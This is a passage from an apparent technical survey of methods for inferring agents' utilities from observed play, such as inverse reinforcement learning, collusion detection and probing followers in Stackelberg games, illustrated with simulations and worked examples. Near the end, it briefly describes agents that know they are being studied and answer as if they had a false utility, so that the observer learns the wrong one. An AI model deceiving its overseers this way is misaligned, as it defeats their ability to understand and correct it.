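The table assumes that the vengeful and spiteful players feel strongly enough to accept a lower payoff, that nobody makes mistakes, and that players decide afresh in each round. Someone who adopted a fixed rule of punishing every defection because the rule was profitable overall might still follow it in the last round, out of habit or because they had bound themselves to it. They would then behave like the vengeful player in that round. To separate the two, an observer could let the player revise the rule before the last round, when keeping it no longer brings any benefit.

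Many records will contain none of these situations, because deterrence can prevent them. If both players believe that the other will punish defection, neither defects and neither has to punish. The record then shows only cooperation, which is equally consistent with a self-interested player who would let the last defection go unpunished and a vengeful one who would accept any loss to punish it.

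## Simulations in which the true utilities are known

Utilities estimated from real play are hard to check because nobody can look up what a poker player or a firm really wanted. In a simulation, a researcher chooses the utilities, trains artificial agents on them until none can gain much by changing strategy, and records how they play. The researcher then runs an estimator on the record alone and compares the estimated utilities with the true ones.

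The researcher can check whether the estimated utilities match the true ones, whether they predict play against new opponents, and whether agents trained on them play like the original agents. A method can reproduce the recorded play almost perfectly and still get the utilities wrong, because many games have the same equilibrium.

### One player at a time

The obvious way to estimate everyone's utilities is to guess them, compute an equilibrium of the resulting game, compare it with the record and adjust the guess. This is slow, because computing an equilibrium is hard, and a game may have several. Fu and colleagues avoid computing equilibria altogether. Their method works as follows:

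1. Record the play. If the game unfolds over time, train a model to imitate each player, so that a computer can simulate how they would respond.
2. Choose one player and hold all the others at their observed strategies. The others then become part of the environment, as traffic is for somebody choosing a route.
3. Solve an ordinary single-agent IRL problem for the chosen player. The computer alternates between looking for a strategy that would have earned more and adjusting the reward function so that the observed strategy compares better. This makes the player's regret as small as possible.
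4. Do the same for each of the other players.

The guarantees depend on how well step 3 works. Suppose a strategy that is best under the learned reward always earns within ε of the observed strategy, whichever of the candidate rewards is the true one. Then no player in the record could have gained more than ε, as measured by the learned rewards, by switching strategies. This also holds for games that unfold over time.

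A stronger guarantee limits regret under the true rewards. If the observed players had a regret of at most δ, then players trained on the learned rewards have a regret of at most 2Nε + δ in the true game, where N is the number of players. With two players, perfect demonstrations (δ = 0) and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.2. But the proof requires that players cannot influence the situations that others will face. This is always true in normal-form games, where everyone chooses once and at the same time, but rarely true in games that unfold over time.

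Errors in the imitation models from step 1 also matter more in long games. If each model chooses differently from the real player in at most a fraction c of cases, the possible error grows by 2rNc/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest reward in a round, N is the number of players and γ is the discount factor. With two players, r = 1, c = 1% and γ = 0.9, the increase is 4, and a player can earn at most 10 in total. At γ = 0.99, the increase is 400, but a player can earn at most 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

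The method's simplicity has another drawback. Because the other players never change their strategies in step 3, the learned reward cannot depend on what they do. It describes how much a player likes each action against the opponents in the record, but not against any others.

### The same play from a different game

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on Keep-Away, a simulated game in which an agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. The agent loses points for its distance from the landmark and the adversary gains them, with a small extra reward that draws the adversary towards the landmark. The stronger guarantee does not cover this game, because a push changes the other player's situation. These are the averages over ten runs:

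| | Largest regret | Agent's return | Adversary's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 0.011 | −3.84 | 0.045 |
| Plain imitation | 0.032 | −3.87 | −0.030 |
| Adversarial imitation | 0.033 | −3.94 | 0.155 |
| One player at a time | 0.067 | −6.50 | −0.122 |
| Random play | 41.3 | −37.5 | −4.13 |

Fu and colleagues consider the three learning methods roughly equivalent because each has a regret close to the demonstrators' and far below that of random play. The fall in the agent's return from −3.84 to −6.50 is less reassuring. It would be impossible at such low regret in an exactly zero-sum game, because players with almost no regret must earn almost the same in every equilibrium. Either the adversary's extra reward allows equilibria with different returns, or the true regret is higher than 0.067. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement of regret depends on how well their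 optimiser finds better strategies.

Plain imitation, which learns no reward, did at least as well at Keep-Away, so success at the game is not evidence that the learned rewards were right. Because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, Fu and colleagues saw no obvious way to measure the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones, so they did not compare them.

Their second test makes the problem visible. In Chicken, two drivers approach a crossing and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point and the other loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. The demonstrations showed driver 1 swerving and driver 2 going straight, which is a Nash equilibrium. From these the method learned the game on the right:

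| Driver 1, driver 2 | True game | Learned game |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 0, 0 | 0.255, −0.233 |
| Swerve, straight | −1, 1 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| Straight, swerve | 1, −1 | −0.245, −0.233 |
| Straight, straight | −10, −10 | −0.245, 0.267 |

The learned game reproduces the observed play with zero regret, but it omits the conflict between the drivers. In the true game, driver 1 gives way to avoid a crash and would much prefer that driver 2 gave way instead. In the learned game, driver 1 likes swerving, driver 2 likes going straight, and neither cares what the other does. Someone using the learned game to investigate whether driver 2 was a bully would therefore find no sign of it.

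Even an observer who knew the points and estimated only w would learn little about driver 2. Going straight is worth 1 − w to driver 2 and swerving is worth 0, so the play implies only that w ≤ 1.

### New opponents

Suppose that driver 1 meets somebody who always swerves. In the true game, driver 1 should go straight and collect the point, but under the learned reward, driver 1 would still swerve. A reward that fits play against one set of opponents can therefore fail when the opponents change, which shows that it did not describe the player's motive.

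Fu and colleagues call the missing property player-agnostic rationality. An estimated reward has it, to within ε, if the most a player could earn under the estimate differs by less than ε from the most they could earn under the true reward, whatever the other players do. The formal definition is slightly too weak for its purpose because it compares only the best attainable totals. An estimate that swapped the values of a player's two actions would satisfy it perfectly and predict the wrong action every time. A useful definition would require the estimate to predict the right choices against any opponents.

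Bergerault and colleagues prove that more demonstrations of the same pair of strategies may not help. Fu and colleagues suggest watching the same player against different opponents, or restricting the possible rewards so tightly that only one fits the observed play. They tested the second remedy.

Auctions suit the second remedy because an ordinary bidder's payoff is simple. The winner gets the item's value minus the price, and the others get nothing. Fu and colleagues simulated auctions with four bidders whose average values for the item were 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0. They smoothed the rules so that a higher bid raised the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The method had to estimate each bidder's average value from the bids alone.

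Inferring bidders' true values is fairly easy in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, because bidders do best to bid their true value. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid, bidders gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them, so the estimation has to account for how much less. The generalised second-price auction, which search engines use to sell advertising slots, also rewards bidding below true value. The estimates came close to the true averages in all three auctions.

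Next came the test with new opponents. In a first-price auction, Fu and colleagues lowered the average values of the other three bidders by 1 and measured how much the first bidder would earn by following each method:

| Method | Original opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, using the true value | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Estimate of one number, the average value | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Flexible utility, learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
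| Plain imitation | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Bidding with the one-number estimate of the utility earned 99% of the best possible payoff against the new opponents in the new auction. Bidding with the neural network's utility, which was learned without restrictions, earned 79%. This was no better than plain imitation of the old bids, which earned 83%, although imitation varied so much between runs that the order of these two means little.

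So the estimate generalised because the researchers had supplied the right form of the utility, and that form cannot represent spite. Suppose a bidder with w = −0.5 values an item at 10, and a rival who won it would make a profit of 4. Losing is then worth −0.5 × 4 = −2 to this bidder, so winning at a price p is worth 12 − p more than losing. The bidder will compete roughly as a self-interested bidder with a value of 12 would, and the one-number model can only account for this with a higher value. Restricting the utility to this form makes the value identifiable, but it also rules out the motive that an investigator might be looking for.

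### Solving for everyone together

Other methods adjust all the players' utilities together. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (MA-AIRL), Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) train two neural networks against each other for each player, an imitator and a classifier. The imitator generates play, and the classifier learns to distinguish it from the demonstrations. The imitator improves until the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

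The classifier's form lets the researchers extract a reward from it. Let q be the probability that the imitator would choose a certain action, and f a score that the classifier learns for that action. The classifier estimates the probability that the action came from a demonstrator as exp(f)/(exp(f) + q). When the imitator matches the demonstrators, the classifier can only guess, so this estimate is ½. Then exp(f) = q, and f is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrators choose the action. Under logit choice, the difference between two such logarithms is β times the difference in utility, so the scores contain information about the player's utilities. Yu and colleagues then separate the immediate reward for an action from the value of the situations the action leads to. They assume that the demonstrators play a unique equilibrium in which each makes a logit response to the others'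 actions.

Yu and colleagues tested it with 200 recorded games per task. In two cooperative tasks, the learned rewards had correlations of 0.88 and 0.85 with the true ones. In a version of Keep-Away, the correlation was 0.72 for the agent and 0.67 for the adversary, whose reward came from keeping the agent away from its goal. A correlation of 0.67 means that the learned reward accounts for less than half of the variation in the true one. When they compared only the rankings, the correlation rose to 0.91 for the adversary and fell to 0.53 for the agent. These results are better than those of the adversarial imitation method that Fu and colleagues also used for comparison. However, a correlation over situations that arose in play does not show what either player would do against a different opponent.

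Goktas and colleagues turn the search for utilities into a game between two imaginary players. The "stabilizer" chooses utilities that make the observed play look as rational as possible. The "destabilizer" looks for the changes of strategy from which the observed players would have gained most under those utilities. Those gains add up to the players' total regret. If the stabilizer can reduce it to zero, the observed play is a Nash equilibrium under the chosen utilities. A computer improves both choices in small alternating steps. When the players' gains are sufficiently well-behaved functions of the unknowns, it needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach an error of ε.

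Goktas and colleagues then generated 500 artificial markets of each of several types and counted how often the method found the true parameters. In most types, buyers with fixed budgets choose between goods. Some buyers treat the goods as substitutes, some want them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and some (Cobb-Douglas buyers) spend a fixed share of their budget on each. In the other two types, firms compete by choosing quantities (Cournot competition) or prices (Bertrand competition).

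| Market | Unknown | True parameters found | Average total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Budgets | 100% | 0.0018 |
| Substitutes | Budgets and tastes | 12% | 0.0119 |
| Fixed proportions | Budgets | 36.8% | 0.2240 |
| Fixed proportions | Budgets and tastes | 1% | 0.1949 |
| Fixed shares | Budgets | 100% | 0.0004 |
| Fixed shares | Budgets and tastes | 99.6% | 0.0004 |
| Cournot | Firms' parameters | 95.2% | 0.0000 |
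| Bertrand | Firms' parameters | 78% | 0.0011 |

The second row shows the same problem as Chicken on a larger scale. The estimated utilities made the observed behaviour almost perfectly rational, but they matched the true ones in only 12% of markets. A buyer who treats goods as substitutes buys only those that offer the best value at current prices, which gives the observer just a few inequalities. When a buyer instead spends a fixed share of their budget on each good, the observer can read their tastes directly from those shares. Whether a good fit is evidence of the right utility therefore depends on the type of game, and an observer can check this in advance by simulating the game.

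### When the play is not quite an equilibrium

In most of these tests, the demonstrators had settled very close to an equilibrium and the record of their play was exact. Real data contain measurement errors and suboptimal decisions. Feik and colleagues examined how such noise affects the estimates when players choose continuous quantities.

The established approach uses the slope of each player's utility. At an equilibrium, no small change in a player's own action should make that player better off, so the estimator searches for utilities whose slopes satisfy this condition. But slopes exaggerate small errors. Suppose a firm's profit from producing q units is q(10 − q), which is highest at q = 5, and a noisy record shows 6. The firm would have gained only 25 − 24 = 1 by producing 5. The slope at 6 is −2, and the established approach multiplies it by the longest possible move in the profitable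 direction, here 6 units down to zero, which gives a penalty of 12. When there are many such penalties, the estimator can reduce them by flattening the profit curves until quantity hardly matters, which is close to the useless answer in which every utility is zero.

Feik and colleagues instead use what they call a suboptimality loss, which is the sum of the players' regrets, averaged over all observations. In the example, it is 1. Like the method of Fu and colleagues, it requires only each player's best response to the others' observed actions. The loss never exceeds the older penalty, and the two are identical when a player's utility is linear in their own action. Under certain conditions on how strongly the players' incentives pull them back to equilibrium, reducing the loss to zero also reduces the error in predicting the equilibrium to zero.

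To compare the new method with the older one, they simulated 50 Cournot games in which 20 firms sold in seven markets, with each firm active in only some of them. Both methods estimated the firms' costs and the demand in each market from 20 observations, then predicted equilibria under 50 new sets of demand conditions. With almost no noise, both predicted almost perfectly. When the noise reached about 5% of the size of the quantities, the older method's prediction error rose sharply, while the new method's grew slowly. With noisy data, extra observations improved the new method's predictions but worsened the older method's.

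This is an improvement for anyone who wants to forecast a market. Feik and colleagues regard prediction as the natural measure of success, though they note that a model can predict perfectly with the wrong parameters. Someone investigating a firm's motives needs the parameters to be right as well. If two firms sell at a price that falls by 1 for each extra unit either produces, a firm that puts weight w on its rival's profit will choose the same quantity as a self-interested firm whose cost per unit is higher by w times the rival's output. With w = −0.2 and a rival producing 3 units, a spiteful firm therefore behaves like a self-interested one with a cost advantage of 0.6 per unit. An observer could distinguish the two by watching the firm as the rival's output varied, since a true cost advantage would stay the same. But the simulated firms all had w = 0, and the estimator assumed this.

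### Planted spite

Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated agents who would give up payoff to make another lose, a kind of agent missing from the tests so far. They gave each agent its own reward and a weight, w, on the others' rewards, hid both, and tried to recover them. In their three-player games, w could lie anywhere from −2.5 to 2.5, so about half the agents had a negative weight and were spiteful.

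Villin and Dimitrakakis's main idea is to observe the same agents in different groups. If A keeps getting in B's way, A may want B to fail or may just want to be in that spot. When A plays with C, who has other goals, A's own wishes stay the same, but harming the partner requires different actions. They prove that if each agent plays in two groups, and the groups create situations that differ enough, the observer can identify every weight exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. In games with n players, n + 1 agents can be enough.

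They tried two ways of estimating the weights. The direct method computes a quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and asks how likely it makes the observed play. The two-step method first estimates the agents' strategies, then asks how close these are to logit responses under the candidate rewards. For comparison, they adapted MA-AIRL and another existing method, MAMQL, to estimate weights. All had the same amount of data, from random games with 512 possible situations. The errors below are on a scale where random guessing scores 1:

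| Method | Error in weights, four groups | Error in weights, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, adapted | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL, adapted | not tested | 3.313 |

The adapted MA-AIRL did three times worse than guessing, even though it was given the agents' true precision. A method can therefore learn rewards that correlate well with the true ones and still be useless for distinguishing kindness from spite.

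These scores are squared errors on an unfamiliar scale. If random guessing means drawing a weight evenly from the permitted range, a score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 in w. That is accurate enough to recognise an agent with w = −1, but an agent with w = −0.2 could easily be mistaken for a self-interested one.

A second experiment used weaker spite. Three simulated chefs, with w between −0.25 and 0, worked in pairs in a small kitchen where they could pass each other ingredients or block the cooking pot. The two-step method scored 0.008 after seeing all three pairs and 0.076 after seeing one. If the scale is the same as before, even the better score means a typical error of at least a quarter, which is as wide as the whole range of the chefs' weights, so the result is weak evidence that the method can detect mild spite. But the method estimated well what the chefs wanted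 for themselves, and Villin and Dimitrakakis used those estimates to build an artificial partner that could be as kind or unkind to a chef as they chose. When they used estimates that mixed up a chef's own wishes with spite, a partner designed to be kind could do harm.

The simulated agents' utilities were easier to infer than those of most real agents. The simulated agents played quantal response equilibria, as the direct method assumes, and knew each other's rewards. Each agent's own reward depended only on the situation and its own action, so an agent could harm another only by changing the situation, as a chef does by blocking the pot. The main results are average errors, which don't show how often the method would misclassify a self-interested agent as spiteful. The agents responded only to the current situation, so none of them punished a past wrong to deter the next one, and the simulations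 therefore did not test whether the method can distinguish deterrence from spite.

### Planted collusion

In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) planted colluders in simulated three-player poker. They gave each colluder a utility equal to its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's, and computed good strategies for maximising it. The colluders did not share information about their cards, which would have been cheating, but they played in ways that helped each other and gained a clear advantage over the third player.

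This utility looks like friendship, with w = 0.9 towards the partner and 0 towards the victim. But the three players' winnings always add up to zero, so the partner's winnings are the negative of the sum of the colluder's and the victim's. Substituting this gives 0.1 × own winnings − 0.9 × victim's winnings, which ranks outcomes the same way as own winnings − 9 × victim's winnings. A colluder who wants to share the profits and a player with an extreme hatred of the victim would therefore have the same preferences in every hand, so no estimate from this game alone could distinguish them.

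Mazrooei and colleagues measured how each player's decisions changed everyone's expected winnings, without trying to estimate utilities. They used a computer strategy to value the position before and after each decision. In their worked example, A's decisions change expected winnings by −3 points for A, +8 for B and −5 for C, while B's decisions change them by +13 for A, −6 for B and −7 for C. One score adds the effects that A and B have on themselves and each other, which gives −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12. The other takes each player's effect on their partner, subtracts their effect on C, and adds the two results, which gives (8 − (−5)) + (13 − (−7)) = 33.

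The simulations used 14 players, seven strong and seven weak, including one pair of colluders at each level. Every group of three played a million hands. Of the 91 pairs, the two colluding pairs had the highest scores on the first measure, at about 101 and 39 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. They ranked second and third on the second measure. The weak colluders lost money overall, so an investigator who looked only for suspicious winners would have missed them. Both pairs still stood out with only 100,000 hands per group, fewer than many online professionals play in a year.

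*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) also detected planted collusion without estimating utilities. It used mutual information, which measures how much one player's actions reveal about another's. This was a good indicator of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in poker.

The poker simulation also included "accidental colluders", meant to represent bad players who have no agreement with anyone. They always played as if they were colluding with whoever sat on one particular side of them. Pairs of these players also received high scores, and one such pair came first on the second measure, ahead of the strong colluders. Mazrooei and colleagues would leave such cases to human investigators. An investigator could check whether a player keeps helping the same partner when the seating changes, as a real colluder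 would, or helps whoever takes the partner's seat, as an accidental colluder would.

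## Experiments in which the observer probes the agent

An investigator can run a small experiment at a poker table by changing the seating to create a situation that would distinguish a colluder from a bad player, instead of waiting for one to arise. An observer can go further by joining the game or paying the players to make some choices more attractive. According to *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), an observer with such influence recovers utilities by designing informative experiments rather than learning from fixed records of equilibrium play.

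Much of this research uses leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games. The observer is the leader and commits to a strategy, which may be a mixture such as patrolling the north of a park on 70% of days. The agent, whose utility is unknown, is the follower and responds after seeing the strategy. Commitment helps the observer know what the agent expected, which an outsider usually has to guess.

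### Two followers who look the same

Bergerault and colleagues prove that a leader who always uses the same strategy may never learn enough to choose a good one, no matter how long the record of play is. Their proof compares two followers, which we can illustrate with a park that has two gates. Each day, the leader and the follower each go to either the north or the south gate. One follower wants to meet the leader, and the other wants to avoid the leader. Each follower gets 0.75 on a day when it succeeds and 0.25 on a day when it fails.

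If the leader tosses a fair coin every day, both gates are worth 0.5 to both followers, so each follower goes north half the time. The leader could not tell them apart however long this continued, but a few days of always going north would be enough. Suppose the leader wants to draw the follower to the north gate as often as possible. At a precision of β = 4, a leader who always goes north draws the first follower there 88% of the time and the second only 12%. Always going south does the reverse. For any mixture the leader picks, the shortfalls from the best strategy against each follower add up to 0.76, so at least one is 0.38 or more. A similar pair of followers exists for any other mixture that the leader might keep repeating.

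A fixed strategy can also hide spite from an observer who knows every payoff. Suppose the leader's mixed strategy gives the leader the same average payoff whatever the follower does. The weight w then has no effect on the follower's choice, and a spiteful follower replies exactly as a self-interested one would. Cautious players often choose such strategies because they protect against the worst reply. To detect spite, the observer has to choose a strategy that lets the follower harm it by giving up a little of the follower's own payoff.

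### Choosing the next strategy

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower makes a logit choice and that its reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The observer has to estimate the weights. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Play a spread of strategies, worked out in advance, to get a rough estimate.
2. Find the weights that make the replies so far most probable.
3. For each strategy the leader could play next, calculate how much information the reply should yield if the current estimate is right. Information counts for more if it concerns combinations of weights about which the record says little.
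4. Play the best strategy, observe one reply, and return to step 2.

The measure in step 3 is Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probabilities of the replies depend on the unknown weights. The prisoner's dilemma shows what it rewards. Suppose the observer plays as leader and cooperates with probability q, the follower's precision β is known, and only w is unknown. One reply then carries information about w equal to

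β² × (4 − q)² × p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that the follower defects. The term 4 − q is the average number of points that the leader loses if the follower defects. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the follower is undecided. A good probe therefore gives the follower a close decision that matters a great deal to the leader.

If β = 1 and the current estimate is w = 0, always defecting yields 3.1 units of information a round and always cooperating yields 0.9. After 100 rounds, the standard error of w would be about 0.06 with the first strategy and 0.10 with the second. If β is also unknown, the algorithm would switch to cooperating after a long run of defection, because separating β from w requires both cooperation and defection.

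The algorithm limits the leader's loss, which is how much worse the leader does with the best strategy for the estimated reward than with the best strategy for the true one. With high probability, this loss is at most of order d/√K after K interactions, ignoring logarithmic terms. Bergerault and colleagues also construct a game in which no method, however it picks its strategies, can guarantee an average loss below about (1/44) × √(d/K) times the leader's largest reward. Both bounds fall as 1/√K, but the first grows with d and the second with √d. They state, without a full proof, that the average loss grows only with √d.

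The algorithm chooses its probes without regard to what the leader wants, and its guarantee holds for any leader's reward of limited size. The estimate therefore has to predict the follower's replies to every strategy the leader might sensibly adopt, which is close to the property that Fu and colleagues found missing when they changed the opponents. A small loss does not by itself mean that the weights w are right, but good predictions across all strategies require roughly the right w if the features include the leader's payoff and some strategies separate it from the follower's own payoff.

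Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, had already used Fisher information to choose the leader's actions. They proved that the estimate converges to the truth but did not bound the error after a given number of rounds. They also considered a leader who loses payoff by experimenting and must balance learning against playing well. In their simulations, a leader who explored reached the best strategy sooner than one who did not.

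### Rangers and poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on records of elephant movements. The simulation represents the park as a grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose how often to use each of 23 patrol routes, and a poacher who knows these frequencies chooses a cell. A cell's value to the poacher depends on its animals and falls by up to two thirds if patrols cover it fully. The algorithm was given the features that mattered to the poacher but not their weights, and it observed up to 1,600 poaching decisions.

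The researchers compared their method with two kinds of baseline. In the first, the leader also chose patrols, but at random, either once at the start or again in each round. The second kind learned from a fixed record of expert play, which was an advantage because finding the best patrols normally requires knowing what poachers want. One of these was a version of Liao and colleagues' zero-sum method, which also used the rangers' moves and so had twice as much data.

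The active algorithm roughly matched or beat all the baselines when the rangers kept their original objective, though the best method using expert records came close. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers ten new objectives, such as protecting particular cells, and allowed no further observation. In a separate artificial game, only one of the leader's actions revealed anything about the follower. The active algorithm found that action quickly, while random probing fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

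These results support probing as a way to predict behaviour, but do not test whether it can detect spite. The simulated poachers followed the assumed logit model exactly, and none of them wished the rangers ill. The list of features did not include the rangers' payoff, so a grudge would have distorted the estimates of how much poachers valued animals or feared patrols. Adding that feature would not have helped in the original game, because the rangers' reward was the exact opposite of the poachers'. A test for spite would need to let poachers harm the rangers without profiting, for example by burning down an empty ranger hut.

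### Why mistakes help

A follower who never makes mistakes reveals only which reply is best. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, show why an imperfect one is easier to learn from. In their example, each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader plays 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

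A perfectly rational follower always plays B, so the leader never learns whether A is slightly worse or terrible for the follower. Against such a follower, the leader does best with action 2. Experiments with people have produced a precision of about 7.6 on this scale. At that precision, the follower plays A about 32% of the time, so the leader can infer that the two replies are almost equally good for the follower. Action 1 is now the better choice for the leader, because it gains about 32 points on average while action 2 loses about 31.

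In the same example, a purely self-interested follower with ordinary human precision would play A against action 2 in almost a third of rounds, losing 0.1 points and reducing the leader's payoff by about 100. An observer could mistake this for extreme spite. To test for spite, the observer could check whether the follower plays A equally often against action 1, where the same mistake benefits the leader.

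If the leader can see the exact probabilities of the follower's replies, Wu and colleagues prove that m suitably varied strategies are enough to recover all the follower's relative utilities, where m is the number of the leader's actions. The number of possible replies makes no difference, because each strategy yields one equation for every reply except a reference one. If the leader sees only single replies, the number of rounds needed for an error of ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, is of the order of

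m × log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of possible replies and ρ is the probability of the rarest reply. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need a number of rounds that grew exponentially with the size of the game.

The benefit has limits, because a follower who chooses at random reveals nothing and one who hardly ever slips reveals very little. The formula for the prisoner's dilemma shows both effects. For a self-interested follower facing a leader who always defects, these are the approximate numbers of rounds needed for a standard error of 0.05 in w, if β is known:

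| Precision β | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 430 |
| 1 | 130 |
| 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 5,500 |

When a very precise follower gives nearly the same reply every time to a strategy, Wu and colleagues suggest that the leader mix that strategy half and half with a random one, in the hope of finding a closer decision for the follower. This improved the estimates in their simulations, but the advantage faded as followers approached perfect rationality.

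### Paying for information

Payments can make an agent nearly indifferent between actions even when no strategy of the leader's would. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study an observer who does not play but can pay the players and send them signals. They assume only that the players are no-regret learners, whose average regret shrinks towards zero as they gain experience, and not that the players are in equilibrium or make logit choices. Many standard learning algorithms have this no-regret property.

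In a simple example, a single learner values defecting 0.6 more than cooperating. The observer starts by paying 1 for either action. Whenever the learner defects, the observer slightly lowers the payment for defecting and raises the one for cooperating. Once the higher payment for cooperating outweighs the learner's preference for defecting, the learner drifts towards cooperating and the payments move back. Over time the average payments settle at about 0.7 for defecting and 1.3 for cooperating, and the gap between them reveals how much the learner prefers defecting.

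This procedure is based on an artificial zero-sum game in which the learner tries to raise its total reward and the observer tries to lower it. The observer's best strategy is to make all actions equally valuable to the learner, which requires payments that offset the differences in the learner's utilities. Searching for the payment at which the learner switches actions would be less reliable, because learners react to accumulated experience and may take a long time to respond to a new offer.

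With several players, the observer studies one at a time. It tells the others which actions to take and pays them enough to comply, and it sends the player under study a special signal that the current payments concern its own choice. The method assumes that players have no regret under each signal separately. To learn all the utilities to within ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds, multiplied by a power of the number of possible outcomes. No method can avoid the 1/ε² factor, because a learner with some remaining regret behaves like one with slightly different utilities and less regret.

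The payments also supply a unit of measurement. A player's replies alone cannot separate strong preferences from careful choice, but a payment in points shows how many points a preference is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player needs an extra 2 − 3w points to be indifferent about cooperating with a cooperator, and 1 − 4w points with a defector. The observer can use signals and payments to make the opponent play either way, and compare:

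| Player under study | Extra payment needed against a cooperator | Extra payment needed against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 2 | 1 |
| Spiteful, w = −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Self-interested, with a hidden cost of 1.5 for cooperating | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Vengeful, w = −0.5 towards defectors only | 2 | 3 |

Spite and the hidden cost look identical against a cooperator, and only the second payment distinguishes them. Two numbers still cannot rule out every alternative. For example, the third row also fits a player with no hidden cost whose w is −0.5 towards cooperators and −0.375 towards defectors, though it would be odd to treat cooperators worse than defectors.

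Zhang and colleagues' method cannot measure the part of a player's utility that depends only on what others do. Someone who enjoys watching a rival lose, but can do nothing to bring it about, behaves like someone who doesn't care. Each payment depends only on what its recipient does, so a spiteful player's resentment of payments to others does not affect its choices or distort the estimate.

An observer who only plays against such learners is less able to infer their utilities. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that a leader cannot recover the follower's utility from play alone unless the game has a convenient structure or the leader knows how the follower learns. Making recommendations may be a cheaper way to probe agents than paying them. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) shows that a moderator who probes the players can, with suitable feedback, identify their payoffs up to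 changes that do not affect behaviour.

### What probing requires

The observer must be able to intervene. A regulator who has only old price records cannot commit to a strategy or offer payments. Even when the observer can intervene, doing so may cause losses. Rangers who leave elephants unguarded to see whether poachers come may lose the elephants. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some games the total payment has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds needed to learn a slightly smaller game. Bergerault and colleagues' guarantee also depends on a long first phase of exploration. If the weights have a total size of at most 1, raising the follower's precision from 2 to 4 makes the required phase about 110 times as long. The required phase may be longer than necessary, since in the Lobéké simulation the algorithm did about as well with no initial exploration as with 50 rounds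 of it.

Well-chosen probes do not help if the feature list omits one of the agent's reasons, such as a seller's unknown cost. Learning a separate utility for every outcome avoids this problem, but it takes many more observations, and the observer must still decide whether a preference for an outcome reflects spite or something else.

The main results also cover one-step games, in which each player makes a single choice per round. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends learning by payments to games with several stages. The observer sees only how each round ended and which decisions the players faced on the way, and the number of rounds needed still grows with 1/ε². The observer learns how much better one choice is than another, taking into account everything that follows in the round.

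That extension does not account for deterrence between rounds. The followers in Bergerault and colleagues' model respond only to the leader's current strategy, and no-regret learners compare their actions as if those actions did not affect the other players' behaviour. An agent that punishes others to deter them fits neither description, so an observer who probes the agent still needs a known last round, just as one who only watches does.

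An agent that knows about the study may also answer as if it had a different utility function. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that the leader then learns this false utility, so the guarantees no longer apply to the agent's true one. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) prove for one class of games that the minimum loss under any learning rule grows with how much the agent can distort its answers.

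## Laboratory auctions in which bidders' values were assigned

Experimenters can decide how much a participant earns by winning an auction, although they cannot choose people's utilities as they can those of simulated agents. If they promise a participant 21 coins for each item won, minus the price, then each item is worth 21 coins to that participant. They can then estimate this value from the bids alone and compare the estimate with the value they assigned. This is the only design that allows such a check with people.

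The experimenters know each bidder's payoff but not their full utility, which may also depend on how much they enjoy winning or hate to see a rival win. So when an estimate differs from the assigned value, the method may have failed, or it may have detected a motive that the experimenters did not assign.

### From regret to a range of values

Estimates of bidders' values usually assume that the bidders are in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed only that bidders learn well enough to have little regret. Regret is how much more a bidder would have gained by repeating the best single bid in every auction, given what the others bid. This assumption is weaker than equilibrium because simple learning rules can keep regret small even if the bids never converge.

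Consider four first-price auctions, in which our bidder wins ties:

| Auction | Rival's bid | Our bidder's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Wins, pays 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Loses |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Wins, pays 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Wins, pays 6 |

The bidder won three auctions out of four and paid 17 in total. If each item was worth v, the average profit was 0.75v − 4.25. Always bidding 4 would have won half the auctions and earned 0.5v − 2 on average, while always bidding 6 would have won them all and earned v − 6. For each candidate value, the regret is the gap between the better of these two and the actual profit:

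| Candidate value | Actual profit | Always bid 4 | Always bid 6 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
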